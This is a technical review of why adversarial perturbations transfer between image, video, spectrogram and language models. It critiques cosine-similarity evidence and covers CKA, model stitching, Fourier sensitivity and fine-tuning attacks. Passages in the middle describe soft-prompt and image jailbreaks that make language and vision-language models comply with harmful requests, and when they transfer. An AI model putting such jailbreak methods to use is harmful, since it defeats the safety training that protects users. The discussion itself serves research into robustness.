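The main comparison used video features from the first block of each video model and image features from whichever layer gave the highest similarity. The supplement by Wei and colleagues repeats the comparison for the second, third and fourth blocks of NL-101, SlowFast-101 and TPN-101, where the cosine similarities on clean clips range from 0.07 to 0.38. The paper describes the features as similar "to a certain extent".

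The comparison also includes clips perturbed by running FGSM and BIM on the video models. These perturbations changed the cosines by at most 0.07, as reported in the supplement. Wei and colleagues infer that the perturbations have little effect on the similarity between the two feature spaces.

### What would unrelated networks score?

A convolutional layer outputs a numbered set of channels, one per filter. The numbering is arbitrary, because shuffling the channels and rearranging the next layer's weights to match doesn't change the network's output. The cosine similarity compares channels that have the same number, but Wei and colleagues trained their video models from scratch, so nothing would make channel 17 of a video model respond to the same pattern as channel 17 of an image model.

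For example, suppose an image model's features are (3, 0, 0, 1) and a video model has the same four features in a different order, (0, 3, 1, 0). The cosine between the two lists is 0, but reordering the second list would raise it to 1.

Why, then, are the measured cosines all positive? Many layers end in a rectifier, which replaces negative values with zero, so no product in the cosine can be negative. For two long, unrelated lists a and b, the cosine is about

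(mean of a × mean of b) / (root mean square of a × root mean square of b)

If the values come from a standard normal distribution with the negative half set to zero, the mean is 1/√(2π), or 0.40, and the mean square is 1/2, so the cosine of two such lists is about (1/(2π)) / (1/2) = 1/π, or 0.32. The cosine is lower for sparser lists. For example, if one feature in ten is active and all active features are equally strong, the mean and the mean square are both 0.1, and the expected cosine is 0.1² / 0.1 = 0.1.

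Only two of the 36 cosines for clean clips in Wei and colleagues' supplement are above 0.32. The rest are no higher than unrelated rectified features could produce. The chance level for these networks may differ from 0.32, because averaging over clips fills in many of the zeros, which raises the chance level, while a few channels with very large averages would lower it. Shuffling one network's channels many times and recomputing the cosine would give the right baseline, but the paper doesn't report one. Some real similarity could also survive the arbitrary channel order, because positions within the frame correspond. Two models that both respond more strongly near the centre of the frame would get a higher cosine, but this would be little evidence of shared edge or texture features.

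Averaging over the clips before computing the cosine also discards how each feature varies from clip to clip. Suppose an image feature takes the values 3, 3, 1, 1 on four clips and a video feature takes the values 3, 1, 3, 1. They separate the clips in unrelated ways, but both average 2. If every feature in both models averaged 2, the cosine would be 1 whatever the features responded to.

The choice of layers raises the cosines further. If the cosines of four candidate layers differed only by chance, the highest would on average be about one standard deviation above their mean. A cosine also requires two lists of equal length, but in a standard ResNet-101 the first block outputs 256 channels and the second 512. Wei and colleagues don't explain how they matched layers of different sizes.

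The perturbations' small effect on the cosines also has a simple explanation. If a cosine mostly reflects how many features are active and how strongly, a small perturbation will hardly change it, whether or not the two models have anything in common.

### Do more similar models transfer better?

A flawed measure of similarity could still be useful if it predicted transfer. For each image model, the table lists the average cosine similarity across the three video models and three blocks in the supplement, and I2V's average success rate against the same video models on Kinetics.

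| Image model | Average cosine | I2V success rate |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 0.26 | 72.8% |
| SqueezeNet | 0.19 | 51.9% |
| VGG-16 | 0.13 | 51.9% |
| AlexNet | 0.12 | 55.1% |

Across the four models, the correlation between cosine similarity and success rate is 0.84, but this depends entirely on ResNet-101, which has the highest value on both. Among the other three, the correlation is negative, and AlexNet has the lowest cosine similarity and the highest success rate. ResNet-101's lead could also come from the architecture it shares with the video models' backbones.

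The cosines also rank the video models inconsistently. One of the three has the lowest cosine with every image model in the third block but the highest in the fourth, so attack success can't match the rankings from both blocks.

The ranking of video models by attack success changes between datasets. Among the three 101-layer video models, NL-101 was the hardest to fool on Kinetics and the easiest on UCF with all four surrogate image models. Wei and colleagues made the UCF models by fine-tuning the Kinetics ones. Unless fine-tuning changed the early layers substantially, the reversal must come from the later layers or from the clips.

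Wei and colleagues write that they chose the image layers to maximise similarity, and elsewhere that they chose the same layers because attacking them worked best. If the most similar layer was also the most effective one to attack in all four image models, similarity would predict success from layer to layer, which would be better evidence. They don't report the cosine similarities of the layers they rejected, so we can't check this.

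### Following the features during an attack

Another measurement avoids the problem of channel order by comparing each network only with itself. As I2V runs, the cosine between the image model's clean and perturbed features falls. Wei and colleagues also recorded the cosine between a video model's clean and perturbed features in its second block, and computed the Pearson correlation between the two curves over the 60 updates. The correlation was close to 1 for NL-101 with all four image models. In their supplement, it ranges from 0.92 to 0.99 for SlowFast-101 and from 0.95 to 0.99 for TPN-101.

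Correlations this high are easy to get from any two curves that fall steadily. If the image model's cosine went 1.0, 0.8, 0.6, 0.4, 0.2 while the video model's went 1.00, 0.99, 0.98, 0.97, 0.96, the correlation would be exactly 1, although the video features had hardly moved. Random noise that grew with every step would also lower both cosines and could give a similar correlation.

The correlations don't track how often the attacks succeed either. AlexNet and ResNet-101 both had a correlation of 0.99 with TPN-101, but on Kinetics, perturbations from AlexNet fooled it on 59.75 per cent of clips and perturbations from ResNet-101 on 87.25 per cent. It would be more informative to measure how far the video features move than whether they move together with the image features.

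Wei and colleagues also compared the penultimate layers of NL-101 and ResNet-101, which both have 2,048 channels. BIM perturbations computed on NL-101 changed the average strength of the channels in both networks, and they take this as a sign that perturbations can transfer between video and image models. However, these perturbations rarely fooled the other video models, so a noticeable change in another network's features is evidently not enough to fool it.

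### Measures that ignore channel order

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) avoids the problem of channel order by comparing how two networks arrange the same set of inputs. First subtract each feature's average over the inputs. Then, for every pair of inputs i and j, compute the dot product of their feature lists, which is high if the network represents the two inputs alike. This gives one table of numbers, K, for the first network and another, L, for the second. CKA is the cosine between the two tables:

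CKA = Σ Kᵢⱼ Lᵢⱼ / (√Σ Kᵢⱼ² · √Σ Lᵢⱼ²)

Reordering the features doesn't change any dot product, and neither does rotating them (replacing them with mixtures that preserve all lengths and angles), so CKA stays the same.

In the next table, four small networks process the same four clips. The features already have an average of zero.

| Network | Feature values on clips 1 to 4 | CKA with P |
|---|---|---|
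| P | 1, 1, −1, −1 | 1 |
| Q | −3, −3, 3, 3 | 1 |
| R | 1, −1, 1, −1 | 0 |
| S | both P's feature and R's feature | 0.71 |

P and Q both group clips 1 and 2 together, so their CKA is 1 despite their opposite signs and different scales. R groups clips 1 and 3 together, so its CKA with P is 0. S contains all the information in P, but its CKA with P is only 0.71 because S also separates clips that P does not separate.

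Model stitching tests more directly whether one network's features are usable by another. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) describes the usual method, mostly applied to image classifiers. The first layers of one network, the front model, feed into a stitching layer, and its output feeds into the last layers of a second network, the end model:

h(x) = g_end(T(f_front(x)))

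Researchers train only T, then measure the combined model's performance on test data. In the small example, stitching S to P works perfectly because T can pass on P's feature and drop R's. Stitching P to S loses whatever S does with R's feature, which P lacks. Stitching results therefore depend on direction, unlike CKA, which is symmetric.

*Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (2025) extends the mathematics to two networks that take different modalities. It shows that kernel alignment, the family of measures that includes CKA, can bound the error after stitching. S and P show that the reverse need not hold, since stitching can work perfectly when CKA is well below 1. Because the stitching layer might learn the task by itself, the 2025 paper also proposes stitching from a network with random weights as a control. If the random network does nearly as well as the trained one,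 the result is weak evidence about the trained network's features.

CKA measurements support the idea that image classifiers have similar early layers. In *The Relationship Between Network Similarity and Transferability of Adversarial Attacks*, Klause and Bunzel (2025) compared a large set of convolutional networks. The average similarity between two networks was 0.45, ranging from 0.32 (VGG11 with batch normalisation and DenseNet201) to 0.57 (SqueezeNet 1.1 and MNASNet 0.5). Similarity was highest in the early layers, fell in the middle and rose again in some of the last layers. Klause and Bunzel suggest that most networks begin by extracting edges and textures and then specialise.

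The link to transfer is less clear. Klause and Bunzel trained a decision tree to predict how often an attack computed on one network would succeed on another, and reported an accuracy of over 90 per cent for some types of attack. But the results varied between subsets of the data. Good predictions also don't show that similarity helps transfer, because the tree could have learned that less similar networks are easier to fool. Some of the other results suggest the opposite. DenseNets had low similarity to other architectures, and for some attacks the more complex networks were more vulnerable to transferred perturbations.

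None of the studies discussed here uses CKA or stitching to compare an image model with a video model, or either of them with a spectrogram model. The evidence from image classifiers makes it plausible that these models share early features, but can't establish that they do.

### What the first filters can have in common

The structure of the first layer gives some idea of how much image and video models could share. A video network's first filter may have separate weights for several consecutive frames. If w_t is the list of weights for frame t, the response to a still clip, in which every frame is the same picture x, is

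Σ w_t · x = (Σ w_t) · x

This equals the response of an image filter whose weights are the sum of the w_t. If a video filter has the same edge-detecting weights for two frames, it detects still edges, as an image filter would. If the weights for the second frame are the negative of those for the first, the sum is zero, so the filter responds only when something changes and has no counterpart in an image model.

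I2V could disrupt a video model's motion features even though its surrogate, an image model, has none. It computes a separate perturbation for each frame, so the perturbations may differ between frames even where the scene doesn't change. The video network would process these differences as change over time. I2V's success therefore doesn't prove that the two models share the features responsible for transfer.

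A spectrogram network can also have edge filters. Horizontal edges mark sustained tones, and vertical edges mark the onset of notes. But height in a spectrogram represents pitch, so moving a horizontal edge up changes the sound, while moving the same edge up in a photograph may only mean that an object is higher in the frame. Image and spectrogram networks may therefore have to combine similar low-level features in quite different ways.

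### Same function, different features

The mathematics of Gupta and colleagues shows that two networks can share all their vulnerabilities without having similar features in the sense of a high cosine. They start from a network f(x) = w · φ(x) with H features and build a second one by transforming the features with an invertible matrix Q and adjusting the final weights to compensate:

φ̃(x) = Q⁻¹φ(x) and w̃ = Qᵀw

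The second network's output is (Qᵀw) · (Q⁻¹φ(x)) = w · φ(x), the same as the first network's for every input. Any perturbation of the input therefore changes both outputs by the same amount. This is called a data-space attack, and it always transfers between these two networks.

A representation-space attack instead adds a change δ directly to the internal features. It changes the first network's output by w · δ and the second's by w · (Qδ), which usually differ. For example, let φ(x) = (3, 1) and w = (1, 0), so the first network's output is 3. Rotating both by 90 degrees gives φ̃(x) = (1, −3) and w̃ = (0, −1), so the second network's output is also 3. Adding (−4, 0) to the features lowers the first network's output to −1 but leaves the second's at 3. In contrast, a change to the input that moves the first network's features to (−1, 1) moves the second's to (1, 1), and both outputs become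 −1.

To find out how well representation-space attacks transfer on average, Gupta and colleagues let Q be a random rotation or reflection. The best attack on the first network with a Euclidean budget of ε is δ = εw/‖w‖. The share of its effect that carries over is

R = w · (Qw) / ‖w‖²

which is the cosine of the angle between w and Qw. R is as likely to be negative as positive, so the attack helps the second network as often as it harms it. The average size of R, ignoring its sign, is about √(2/(πH)). With 2,048 features, that is 0.018, so less than 2 per cent of the effect typically survives. The chance that R exceeds 0.1 in either direction is below 0.0001. The paper describes the size of the effect as falling exponentially with H, but by its own formula the average size falls only with the square root of H. What falls exponentially is the chance of a large effect.

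I2V is a data-space attack because it changes pixels, although its objective is defined on features. Rotating the features preserves lengths and angles, so the cosine between φ(x + δ) and φ(x) is the same in a network φ and its rotated copy φ̃, and I2V would lower it equally in both. Yet the cosine between φ(x) and φ̃(x), the kind of comparison Wei and colleagues made between image and video models, would typically be close to zero. I2V can therefore transfer without a high cosine between networks.

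The theorem assumes that the two networks compute the same function, so it can't explain why separately trained networks would agree. An image model and a video model don't even share a set of labels. Gupta and colleagues also acknowledge that real networks differ by more than a rotation.

### Tests on trained networks

To test the distinction on real networks, Gupta and colleagues trained ten ResNet18 classifiers on CIFAR-10 that differed only in their random seed. They selected 20 pictures from one class and computed a universal perturbation to make the networks assign them all to one other class. They computed some perturbations on the pixels and others on the activations of layer 1, 5, 7 or 9, using one to seven of the networks as surrogates.

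Pixel perturbations worked about as well on new networks as on their surrogates, or slightly worse. Activation perturbations also worked on their surrogates but rarely on new networks, and using more surrogates or a larger budget didn't help them transfer. Some attacks on layer 1 did transfer, however. Gupta and colleagues suggest that the networks' representations have not yet diverged much at that depth, which fits the higher CKA of early layers in image classifiers. Position may also matter, since a perturbation concentrated in one corner of the activation maps stays there whatever the order of the channels.

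The perturbation budgets ranged from 0.25 to 1.0. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, the smallest budget is 64 steps out of 255, four times the usual limit. A universal perturbation of that size could contain a visible pattern typical of the chosen class, which would unsurprisingly fool every network if it did. If the pixels were rescaled by their standard deviation, as is common with CIFAR-10, the smallest budget would be closer to 16 steps.

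The experiments on language models are more useful for deciding what kind of similarity matters. The representation-space attack was a "soft prompt", a list of 80 vectors placed before the text to make the model comply with harmful requests. Gupta and colleagues computed soft prompts on one model and tried them on others with vectors of the same length. The prompts almost never worked on independently developed models, but they often worked across 13 versions of one Llama model (the original and checkpoints fine-tuned on three different datasets).

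They then compared the models' activations on 100 text samples.

| Pair of models | Average cosine | CKA | Do soft prompts transfer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Versions of one Llama model | Above 0.9 | Above 0.99 | Often |
| Independently developed | Below 0.05 | From about 0.4 to 0.99 | Rarely |

Cosine separates the two groups completely, but CKA does not. Some independent models had a CKA as high as 0.99 and a cosine close to zero, as we would expect if their features were rotated copies of each other. A representation-space attack works only if the directions themselves match, so a low cosine predicts its failure better than a high CKA predicts its success. The cosine is also easier to interpret here than for image and video models, because these activations can be negative and the cosine between unrelated ones averages close to zero.

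A CKA of 0.99 on 100 samples is weaker evidence of shared structure than it seems, because the ordinary form of CKA is high even for unrelated networks when there are few inputs and many features. If the features are independent and normally distributed, CKA is about H/(H + n) for H features and n inputs, which gives 0.98 for 4,096 features and 100 inputs. Real features are far from independent, and some pairs scored only 0.4, so chance can't account for everything.

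Gupta and colleagues also mention work arguing that models' internal representations converge as the models grow. If the directions converge as well as the overall structure, representation-space attacks may start to transfer between independent models.

### Vision-language models

Two 2024 studies (Schaeffer et al.; Rando et al.) found that image jailbreaks rarely transfer between vision-language models. An image jailbreak is a perturbed image that makes a model ignore its safety training. This result was puzzling because perturbed images often transfer between image classifiers, and written jailbreaks often transfer between language models.

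Gupta and colleagues attribute the failures to the projector, which converts pictures into vectors for the language model. Different projectors produce different vectors for the same picture. In their account, the picture acts on the language model like a representation-space attack, while the model's true input is text.

Several of their findings support this. Text attacks computed on two vision-language models transferred to others, although success ranged from 0 to 100 per cent. These attacks seemed to transfer better between models built on the same language model. The projectors' outputs for the same pictures were dissimilar in every pair of models they compared, but by the last layer, models with the same language model represented the pictures very similarly. When Gupta and colleagues optimised the projector's output directly, instead of the picture, the attacks did transfer.

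But this stretches the meaning of "data space", because the picture is part of the input and every model receives the same pixels. By the theorem, two models that computed the same function of pictures and text would share every image attack, even if their projectors differed. The failure to transfer shows that the models respond differently to perturbed pictures. Dissimilar projector outputs may be the reason, but calling the picture a representation doesn't establish that.

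These models are also useful for testing the low-level explanation. Gupta and colleagues describe how developers take a trained vision encoder and train the projector and language model around it. Two models built on the same unchanged encoder have identical visual features, from edges to whole objects. Schaeffer and colleagues found little or no transfer to any model they held out, even from eight surrogates at once. If their tests included pairs with a common encoder, which is likely within a single family of models, even identical visual features were not enough for these attacks to transfer.

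Other attacks on such models do transfer, including those of Huang and colleagues on video language models and of Lu and colleagues on Gemini 2.0 Flash. Gupta and colleagues list further exceptions and point out that these involve easier goals than a universal jailbreak. Some attacks put meaningful content into the image, some are only meant to make the output more toxic in general, and some work on one image and one goal at a time. It is unclear which of these differences matters most.

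The attack's goal probably explains much of the contrast. A jailbreak has to push the language model towards one kind of behaviour, so the direction of the change matters, and different projectors can map the same change to different directions. An attack that succeeds with any wrong answer mostly avoids this problem.

### Same information or same geometry?

"Shared features" can mean that two networks contain the same information, so that one network's features can be computed from the other's. Stitching tests this only for the information used by the network that supplies the later layers. The term can also mean that the networks have the same geometry, so that inputs close together in one are close together in the other. CKA measures this regardless of rotation, while raw cosine similarity is high only if the individual directions also match.

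Adversarial perturbations can transfer between networks whose hidden layers hold partly different information and have different geometry. For example, two networks might take a picture with two rows of two pixels. One network's hidden layer computes the sum of each row, and the other's computes the sum of each column. Both networks then output the total of their two sums, so their outputs are always equal and every perturbation transfers. But the row sums can't be computed from the column sums, and if the pixels vary independently with equal variance, the CKA between the hidden layers is only 0.5. Stitching the first part of one network to the last part of the other would still succeed, because the output depends only on the total, and the stitching layer can set each of the second network's two hidden units to half the total.

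Similarity on clean inputs isn't sufficient for transfer either. Suppose two neighbouring pixels have the same value in every clean picture, and one network uses only the left pixel while the other uses only the right. Their features are identical on clean pictures, so they score perfectly on cosine, CKA and stitching. But an attack that changes only the left pixel fools the first network and doesn't affect the second. Real pictures are close to this case because neighbouring pixels usually have similar values, and adversarial perturbations can make them differ.

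This may also explain the conflicting evidence on internal geometry. Gupta and colleagues argue that geometry matters for representation-space attacks and that data-space attacks generally transfer without it. But they cite earlier work by Wiedeman and Wang that links failed transfer between image classifiers to low linear correlation between the networks' features. The two findings are compatible if poorly correlated features indicate that the networks compute different functions away from clean data, but do not directly cause transfer to fail.

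Shared features could explain transfer in I2V only if pixel changes chosen to disrupt an image model's features also disrupt the features that the video model's answer depends on, and do so more than random changes of the same size. This condition is more specific than general similarity between image and video models. They could meet it even if the cosine between their features were near zero, and a cosine near 1 wouldn't guarantee that they do.

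## Could similar architecture or inherited weights produce the same transfer?

Pixel changes that disturb an image model's features might also disturb a video model's features because the two models use the same operations, because one started from the other's trained weights, or because they were trained on similar images for similar tasks. In the I2V experiments, all four image models and all six video models were convolutional, so how convolution affects perturbations matters for all the results.

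### Stripes that convolution amplifies

Tsuzuku and Sato (2018), in *On the Structural Sensitivity of Deep Convolutional Networks to the Directions of Fourier Basis Functions*, find that the perturbations that disturb convolutional layers most are waves, which in a picture look like regular stripes of one width and one direction. Any picture is a sum of waves, and a convolution changes only the strength and position of each wave. This is exact if the filter wraps around from each edge of the picture to the opposite one. The filter's gain for a wave is the wave's new strength divided by its old strength.

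Suppose one filter detects edges by subtracting each pixel from its right-hand neighbour, and another blurs by averaging the two. The table shows each filter's gain for three perturbations to a row of pixels.

| Perturbation | Edge filter | Blur filter | Both in turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 4, 4, 4, … (no stripes) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 4, 0, −4, 0, … (medium stripes) | 1.41 | 0.71 | 1 |
| 4, −4, 4, −4, … (finest stripes) | 2 | 0 | 0 |

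The edge filter doubles the amplitude of the finest stripes, turning 4, −4, 4, −4 into −8, 8, −8, 8, while the blur filter removes them. Gains multiply from layer to layer, so a network that applies both filters responds most strongly to medium stripes, although neither filter does so on its own.

Tsuzuku and Sato prove the general version. In a stack of convolutional layers without activation functions, some single wave, with its own strength in each colour channel, changes the output as much as any perturbation of the same Euclidean length can. This also holds with normalisation layers and skip connections (which add a layer's input to its output). Layers that shrink the image mix a few waves together, so the worst perturbation is then a combination of those waves. The proof doesn't cover the activation functions that real networks apply between layers, so the result is a hypothesis for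 those networks.

The result holds whatever weights a network has learned, and the weights only determine which wave does the most damage. Without convolution, the worst perturbation of a 224 × 224 colour picture could be any pattern of 150,528 numbers. Convolution limits it to a wave defined by a stripe width, a direction and a mix of colours, so two separately trained networks are much more likely to share a worst perturbation. Small filters narrow the options further. When Tsuzuku and Sato trained 3 × 3 filters to respond to one wave, the filters also responded strongly to waves of similar width and direction.

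To test the hypothesis, the researchers added one wave at a time to a batch of pictures and counted how many predictions changed, including predictions that were already wrong. For ImageNet, they then chose one wave and added it to every picture for all four networks. The table gives the percentage of predictions that changed.

| Perturbation | Budget | GoogLeNet | ResNet-50 | VGG-16 | DenseNet |
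|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 10/255 | 8.2 | 8.5 | 11.5 | 9.5 |
| One wave | 10/255 | 34.6 | 38.7 | 49.7 | 36.8 |
| Earlier universal perturbations | 10/255 | 45.5 | 49.7 | 64.8 | 56.0 |
| Random noise | 20/255 | 14.9 | 16.1 | 19.7 | 16.7 |
| One wave | 20/255 | 62.3 | 68.5 | 76.3 | 63.5 |

The wave was 66 to 78 per cent as effective as the universal perturbations that Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues had optimised on trained networks. No surrogate model produced the wave. Two whole numbers define it by setting how often its stripes repeat across and down the picture. But Tsuzuku and Sato chose those numbers by averaging results over the same four networks, so an attacker who couldn't query the targets might pick a weaker wave.

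A comparison on smaller datasets suggests that one wave worked on all four networks because they use convolution, rather than because they all learned from ImageNet. Tsuzuku and Sato trained several convolutional networks and a multilayer perceptron, in which every first-layer unit has a separate weight for every pixel, on the same pictures. The convolutional networks were usually especially sensitive to certain waves, while the perceptron usually was not.

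But convolution alone isn't enough. On CIFAR-10, the most effective wave changed between 50.7 and 72.2 per cent of the predictions of LeNet, VGG and DenseNet, with a perturbation limit of 10/255. When the same three architectures were trained on MNIST's handwritten digits, the most effective wave changed at most 0.4 per cent of predictions, even with three times the limit. Since the architectures were the same, training must help to create the weakness. Tsuzuku and Sato suspect that networks capture the true signal better in MNIST because the dataset is easier and more uniform.

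Ordinary attacks seem to exploit the same weakness. The earlier universal perturbations, computed on six networks, contained similar waves, concentrated in the low and middle frequencies to which the ImageNet networks were sensitive. On the smaller datasets, perturbations from the one-step attack, FGSM, also concentrated on the sensitive waves. These varied with the dataset and the architecture and were not always the highest-frequency ones.

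The same reasoning extends to video networks whose filters span several frames, where the waves have a flicker rate as well as a width and a direction. Stripes that stay still from frame to frame are a special case of these waves. The reasoning also extends to convolutional networks for spectrograms, although training on sound might make them sensitive to different stripes. Tsuzuku and Sato did not test either kind of network.

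### Which design choices affect transfer?

Architectures differ in more than whether they use convolution. Hwang, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Similarity of Neural Architectures using Adversarial Attack Transferability*, turned transfer into a measure of similarity and applied it to 69 ImageNet classifiers. For two models A and B, they took pictures that both classified correctly and computed

S(A, B) = log(½ (a + b))

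where a is the percentage of these pictures that fool B after an attack on A, b is the percentage that fool A after an attack on B, and log is the natural logarithm. If every attack transfers in both directions, S is log 100, or 4.61. The attack took 50 small steps with a budget of 8/255. All 69 models had accuracies between 79 and 83 per cent, which makes it unlikely that the results merely reflect differences in quality.

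The score is a transfer rate, so a high score can't explain why two models share perturbations, but comparing scores can show which design choices correlate with transfer. Hwang and colleagues described each model by 13 choices, such as its activation function and the form of its first layer. They trained a regression model to predict a pair's score from the choices on which the two models differed, then shuffled one choice at a time to see how much the predictions changed.

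The basic type of network (convolutional, transformer or perceptron-based) mattered most. The first layer's design and the input image size mattered about as much as the normalisation, the activation function and the presence of attention layers. Depth-wise convolution, which filters each channel separately to reduce computation, made little difference.

Hwang and colleagues also sorted the models into ten clusters by score. One cluster contained twelve networks, mostly ResNet variants, and its most typical feature was a first layer of 7 × 7 filters. Another contained mostly transformers that begin by cutting the picture into patches of 4 × 4 pixels, but it also included ConvNeXt-T, a convolutional network that begins the same way. Of two plain vision transformers, the one with patches of 16 × 16 pixels was in a cluster with other transformers, and the one with patches of 32 × 32 was in a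 cluster with several convolutional networks. The two also differed in size, but that is unlikely to explain the split, since a small and a larger version of another transformer, DeiT, shared a cluster.

The first layer computes a network's lowest-level features, so these clusters fit the low-level explanation at least as well as the architectural one. Earlier work that Hwang and colleagues cite found a similar effect in video models. The structure of the first layer made frames at regular intervals, such as every fourth frame, more vulnerable than the rest.

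To compare architecture with training, they then retrained ResNet-50 and a small vision transformer, ViT-S, with new random weights, new settings such as the learning rate, and different training methods, including some that use no labels. The table gives the average scores, with the corresponding transfer rates in brackets.

| What differed between the two models | ResNet-50 | ViT-S |
|---|---|---|
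| Random starting weights | 4.23 (69%) | 4.21 (67%) |
| Training settings | 4.05 (57%) | 4.22 (68%) |
| Training method | 3.27 (26%) | 3.44 (31%) |
| Architecture (average over all 69 models) | 2.73 (15%) | 2.73 (15%) |

Hwang and colleagues conclude that architecture affects similarity more than training does. But changing only the training method accounts for 64 per cent of the drop in score from the first row to the last for ResNet-50, and 52 per cent for ViT-S. The last row doesn't reflect architecture alone either, because the 69 models also differed somewhat in how they were trained. However, training without labels is a bigger change than most of those models would show. It is therefore hard to say which factor matters more, and Li and colleagues' experiments give reason to take the training objective seriously.

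The attack may exaggerate the role of architecture, since attacks that take many small steps tend to overfit to the surrogate. Hwang and colleagues tried several other attacks, including two designed to transfer, and found that the scores correlated strongly with those from the original attack. The ranking of pairs is therefore probably reliable, but a better attack might narrow the gap between similar and dissimilar architectures.

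### ResNets on both sides of the I2V experiment

The six I2V targets all used a three-dimensional ResNet as their backbone, the part that extracts features. ResNet-101 was the best single surrogate against each, on both Kinetics and UCF. The table compares its success rates on Kinetics, in per cent, with the average for AlexNet, SqueezeNet and VGG-16.

| Target | ResNet-101 | Average of the other three | Difference |
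|---|---|---|---|
| NL-101 | 56.3 | 40.3 | 16.0 |
| NL-50 | 64.5 | 50.7 | 13.8 |
| SlowFast-101 | 74.8 | 60.6 | 14.2 |
| SlowFast-50 | 77.0 | 59.6 | 17.4 |
| TPN-101 | 87.3 | 58.1 | 29.2 |
| TPN-50 | 90.3 | 66.2 | 24.1 |

The architecture explanation predicts this. Matching the depth exactly seems to add little, since the average difference is 19.8 points for the 101-layer targets and 18.4 for the 50-layer ones. That fits the clusters of Hwang and colleagues, which group ResNet-50 with ResNet-101.

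The advantage is nearly twice as large against the TPN models as against the others, which a shared backbone doesn't explain. This may be because TPN merges features from several layers, so a disturbance in the middle layers, which I2V targets, may reach the model's output more directly. If so, transfer depends on the features the attack disturbs as well as the architecture that produced them.

The other three surrogates don't have the ResNet design, yet perturbations made with each one fooled the video models on more than half of the clips on average. Transfer therefore doesn't require matching backbones, although it might require that both models use convolution. ResNet-101 is also the most accurate image classifier of the four, and a more accurate surrogate may have learned more of the patterns that video models use. Wei and colleagues didn't include a surrogate with similar accuracy but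 a different design, which would have helped separate the effects of accuracy and design.

In Naseer and colleagues' results, perturbations from the transformer DINO had a larger effect on the convolutional ResNet3D than on the transformer TimeSformer. This counts against a simple rule that perturbations transfer best between similar architectures. However, ResNet3D was also less accurate than TimeSformer on clean video and may simply have been easier to fool, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of architecture.

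### How a video network can inherit an image network's weights

A video model that starts from an image model's weights would share its features for a much more direct reason. The usual method is inflation, which the video network I3D made popular:

1. Take each trained filter of an image network and copy it across T consecutive frames.
2. Divide the copies by T.
3. Train the resulting network on video.

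Inflating an image filter w across T frames produces T copies, each equal to w/T. The copies add up to w, so the inflated filter responds to a still clip as the original responds to a single frame. For example, if an edge filter gives 30 for a picture, inflating it across three frames yields 10 from each frame, which again totals 30. Before it is trained on video, an inflated network therefore treats a still clip as the image network treats the picture, apart from effects at the first and last frames.

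If an attacker perturbs each frame t by δₜ, the inflated filter's response changes by the average of w · δₜ over the T frames. For example, if the perturbations lower the image filter's response by 12, 9 and 15 on three frames, they lower the inflated filter's response by their average, 12. An attack that shifts the filter's response in the same direction on every frame therefore keeps its effect, while random noise that differs from frame to frame partly cancels out. I2V perturbs each frame separately but with the same aim, so it would work well against an inflated target.

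Inflating an image model into a video model can reuse its architecture without its trained weights. GluonCV's *Getting Started with Pre-trained I3D Models on Kinetcis400* explains that developers can reuse the architecture and can also start from the weights. If we know only that a target has a "3D ResNet backbone", we can't tell whether its developers also used an image model's weights.

### Where did the I2V targets get their weights?

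Wei and colleagues write that they trained their six video models from scratch on Kinetics-400, then fine-tuned them on UCF-101. Taken literally, this means the models inherited no weights from ImageNet training.

The code released with *Boosting the Transferability of Video Adversarial Examples via Temporal Translation* (Wei, Chen and colleagues, 2022) leaves some room for doubt. The paper introduced a related attack, which is one of the baselines in the I2V experiments. Its code covers the same six types of model and also uses 32-frame clips, taking every other frame for Kinetics. But according to its instructions, the Kinetics models came already trained from GluonCV, an open-source library of computer-vision models, and the researchers only fine-tuned the models on UCF-101.

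The two experiments may have used different weights. If they used the same ones, "from scratch" refers to training by the library's developers, and whether the models inherited ImageNet weights depends on how those developers trained them. The settings files for the non-local and SlowFast models don't list ImageNet weights as a starting point. This is only weak evidence that the models didn't inherit them, because a library can apply defaults that its settings files don't mention.

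Other libraries do this differently. MMAction2's *recognition models* page lists an I3D network with a ResNet-50 backbone, trained on Kinetics-400, that started from ImageNet weights. PySlowFast offers ImageNet weights as an optional starting point. The target models in two papers can therefore share an architecture name and training videos even though only one of them started from an image model's weights.

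The cosine measurements make it unlikely that the I2V targets remained close copies of the surrogate. Inflation keeps the order of a network's channels, so if a 101-layer target had started from the surrogate's weights, each of its channels would at first have matched the surrogate's channel of the same number. But in the I2V supplement, which probably includes a comparison of matching blocks, ResNet-101's cosines with the targets are close to what unrelated networks could produce. The targets could still have started from a different ImageNet network, or moved far from their starting point during training.

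If the targets did start from ImageNet weights, this would affect the results for all four surrogates. AlexNet's weights can't fit into a ResNet, but a video model that began as an ImageNet ResNet would have learned from the same photographs and labels as AlexNet. I2V's success would then be closer to the familiar transfer between image classifiers, and weaker evidence of what images and videos have in common.

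### Attacks that exploit fine-tuning

Fine-tuning continues a model's training on a new task, usually after replacing its output layer. It tends to change the early layers least, partly because their edge and texture detectors are useful for most visual tasks and need little correction. Another reason is that the training signal reaching these layers tends to be smaller.

For example, suppose a network multiplies its input by an early weight of 1 and then by a new output weight that starts at 0.1. For an input of 1 it outputs 0.1, but the correct output is 1. With half the squared error as the loss, the gradient is −0.9 × 0.1 = −0.09 for the early weight and −0.9 × 1 = −0.9 for the output weight, so the output weight moves ten times as far in the first step. Developers also often use a low learning rate or freeze the early layers, which keeps those layers even closer to the original.

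An attacker who has the original model therefore has a good copy of the fine-tuned model's early layers, even without knowing anything about the new task. A perturbation changes the early features of both models by nearly the same amount. In *Pre-trained Adversarial Perturbations* (2022), Ban and Dong use this similarity to make universal perturbations. Their attack raises the activations of the original model's low-level layers as much as the limit on perturbation size allows, so that the later layers of any fine-tuned version receive unusually strong input. They found that these perturbations remain effective after fine-tuning.

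This attack is the clearest case of transfer achieved by deliberately disturbing low-level features. It works because fine-tuning starts with a copy of those features, so it can't show that independently trained models share them. The attacker also raises activations without needing to know how later layers use each feature, which avoids the problem of choosing which way to push a feature that two models use differently.

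The most vulnerable layers aren't always the early ones. *Downstream Transfer Attack* (2024) perturbs images on a pre-trained vision transformer and tests them on fine-tuned versions. Like I2V, it uses the cosine similarity between clean and perturbed features. It first looks for the model's most vulnerable layer, whose depth varies with the pre-training method. A model that learned by filling in hidden patches may be most vulnerable at a different depth from one that learned from labels, even if both have the same architecture. A perturbation can transfer through inherited weights at any depth, as long as fine-tuning has left them mostly intact.

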